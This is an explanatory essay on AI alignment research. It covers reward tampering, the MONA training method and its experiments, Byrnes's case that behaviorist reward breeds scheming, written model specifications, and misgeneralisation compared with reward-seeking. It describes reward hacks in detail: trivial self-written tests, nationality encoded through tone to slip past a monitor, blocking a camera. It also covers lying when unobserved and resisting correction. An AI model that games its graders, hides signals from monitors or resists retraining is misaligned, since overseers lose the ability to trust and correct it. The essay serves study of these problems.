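Even an agent that never rewrites its reward function may have reason to feed it false information. In the ten-step example, suppose the reward function uses a camera to monitor the work and gives a reward of 1 for each completed task it detects. The agent spends one step taping a picture of four completed tasks over the lens, then receives 4 per step for the other nine. The present function gives this plan 36, compared with 10 for honest work. This is the same problem as the delusion box, and judging plans by the present function does not prevent it. If the agent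 needs the same camera to find its way around, it has some reason to keep the lens clear, but that reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. The reward function could examine the whole record of the agent's actions and observations, and withhold reward if the agent had taped a picture over the lens. In the extreme case, it would reward only one exact sequence of actions, but designers who knew that sequence could program it directly. The other remedy, from Bill Hibbard, bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped up a picture knows it is a picture, so the picture doesn't change its belief about how many tasks it has completed.

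The reward function must then be able to read the agent's beliefs. Suppose one version of the agent represents 90 per cent confidence that a task is complete as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the earlier version would reward the later one for doing the opposite of what the designers want. Reading beliefs is far harder in a large neural network, where nobody has labelled the numbers.

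Under the stated assumptions, these designs can together remove the incentive to tamper, but designers must still write a good reward function. The designs also suit agents that consult a reward function as they plan. A trained language model normally does not do this, so developers would need another way to give it this kind of aim.

### Approval of each step

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the technique that might limit an agent's wants, changes training instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check and later exploiting its absence. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows. MONA gives it credit only for

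r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for correctness, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the model has no incentive to write tests that make its later work easier.

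The results fitted this account. Ordinary training produced higher measured scores than MONA but worse code, based on a separate set of good tests, even though both methods used the same grading of each step.

In the second experiment, a model summarised each loan application, then decided whether to grant the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully when an applicant was English rather than Welsh. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality,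 and the swap didn't affect its performance.

The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box, but the agent can block the camera's view and score twice. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. The short-sighted agent was less reliable when the approval was poorer, though even very noisy approval could produce good behaviour if the agent looked a few steps ahead.

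Approval has to come from predicting whether a step will help, not from observing what it leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues approved loan summaries according to the decisions a frozen copy of a model then made, the hidden signals returned. The agent had learned to write in a tone that led the frozen model to the profitable answer.

MONA reduces an agent's performance. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and patch. Byrnes rejects it for advanced AI mainly because he expects it to limit what the AI can do. But in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he also suggests that similar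 features of today's training help limit long-term power-seeking, and he worries that developers will give up these features to make AI more capable.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs when it wrote its code. An agent trained this way may also want approval just as another agent wants reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to make a human rater think well of its action. MONA limits what a reward-seeker can gain by planning ahead, but it does not give the agent an aim other than reward.

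### Rewards that respond to motives

Byrnes argues that the problem is "behaviorist" reward, which depends only on an agent's outward behaviour and its results. Overseers who try to punish lying punish only the lies they catch. Suppose an agent has ten chances to break a rule, and its overseers would notice nine of the violations. Each violation earns 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if it is noticed. Always obeying earns 0, always breaking the rule earns −8, and breaking it only when nobody will notice earns 1. Training therefore favours an agent that cares about getting caught rather than about the rule.

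One reply is that developers could set traps, tempting the agent to misbehave and punishing it when it does. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The punishments teach the prisoner which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave, and he will if the guards are gone and the gate is open. Another reply is that training tends to produce simple rules, and "never lie" is simpler than "never lie unless nobody will find out". Byrnes answers that game-playing programs already learn exceptions like this, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

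*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* concludes that superintelligent AI would by default lie and steal whenever this benefited it, with "callous indifference" to whether people lived or died. The forecast is about future systems that learn mainly through reinforcement. Hacker-Opus fits it only partly, since it appeared aligned where causing harm could not raise its score.

People also learn from reward, yet most of them are not callous. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) imagines an all-powerful being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens would distress him as immediately as stubbing his toe. His brain's reward function responds to his thoughts, so he would feel this distress even if the act stayed secret.

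His tentative explanation is that part of the brain learns to recognise people from their faces, voices and touch. It learns only when people are present, but it also responds to the thought of someone who is absent. Taking advantage of an absent friend therefore still feels bad, and getting away with it does not weaken that feeling. If this part of the brain kept learning when nobody was there, it would soon learn that the friend's suffering had no consequences and stop responding.

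Byrnes gives approval a similar role. People find it rewarding to impress their friends and to imagine what their friends would think of them, and he identifies the second of these with pride. Pride depends on what someone is doing now, so it doesn't directly encourage long-term plotting, but the wish to impress a friend tomorrow can encourage plotting and lead to deceit.

An AI could have aims about how it acts as well as about the result. Byrnes imagines a machine that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on whether people will remain in control. If the machine cared only that people end up in control, it could disempower them for years and restore them later. Because it wants them to remain in control throughout, it could not count such a plan as a success.

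Nobody has yet built a reward function like this for a capable AI. Its designers would need to identify thoughts about people inside a neural network and reward or punish those thoughts without teaching the network to disguise them. Byrnes says he doesn't have all the answers, and notes that an AI might learn compassion for other AIs but not for people. Rewarding thoughts also doesn't guarantee good motives. Curiosity is a reward of this kind, and he thinks it makes AI harder to align. The human example is encouraging but imperfect, since people can learn to feel little for those they regard as outsiders.

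### Values a model holds as its own

Developers of language models usually write down how they want a model to behave and train it to fit the description. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to relying on strict rules, and that it hopes Claude will hold those values as its own. Anthropic was wary of training a model to care only about conforming to an outside authority, partly because a model that stopped conforming would have no other ethical grounding. It also asks Claude to give priority to human oversight, in case training has instilled the wrong values.

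OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in 2025, is more restrictive. It limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions and rules out additional goals such as preserving itself or acquiring resources. A model that fit either company's description would not sacrifice its task to get a higher score.

Writing down an aim does not ensure that a model acquires it. The late o3 checkpoint could recall what OpenAI's leadership wanted and still side with the grader, and Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to explain away their written rules. Byrnes's essay describes the general worry that a language model gets much of its good behaviour from text, but reinforcement learning gradually corrupts that behaviour, so more reinforcement learning leaves less of the text's influence.

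Under Marks and colleagues' persona account, a well-chosen character could also guide what the model learns from reward, because the model would interpret each task as that character would. But character can work against other safeguards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model with a strong character may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. MONA can remove the incentive for a hack, but it can't stop a model from pursuing one for other reasons.

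### When the other aim is wrong

An agent that cares nothing for reward can still game or misgeneralise a badly specified aim, so a sceptic might say that replacing reward with another aim makes little difference. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past its coin without any interest in reward. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable proxies also applies to a learned utility function or an overseer's approval, because it concerns the mismatch between two measures, not the agent's motives.

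These failures become more common for different reasons, though. Suppose one coding agent seeks reward and exploits every fault in its grader. Another sincerely wants to write working programs, but has learned to make them work only for the kinds of input it saw in training. If 10 per cent of tasks have a faulty grader and 20 per cent involve unfamiliar inputs, the reward-seeker fails on 10 per cent of tasks and the sincere agent on 20 per cent. If the developers then give both agents work that is harder to check, and the share of tasks with faulty graders rises to 60 per cent, the reward-seeker fails on 60 per cent while the sincere agent still fails on 20 per cent. With perfect graders, the reward-seeker would never fail, but the sincere agent would still fail on 20 per cent.

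Developers can reduce the sincere agent's failures by training it on more varied tasks, as placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels helped the CoinRun agent. Its failures are also easier to find than the reward-seeker's. It makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone checks, so a test with unfamiliar inputs will expose them. The reward-seeker fails where it expects the grader to miss the fault, and developers may be relying on the same grader to measure its performance.

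This advantage depends on the agent not defending its aim. If it cares about the distant future and realises that its developers want something else, it may hide its mistakes and resist correction, as the present-function agent did when it blocked the change to its reward. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode has no such reason to resist retraining after the episode ends. Replacing reward with another aim is therefore safer only if the new aim is close to right, or if the agent will let people change it.
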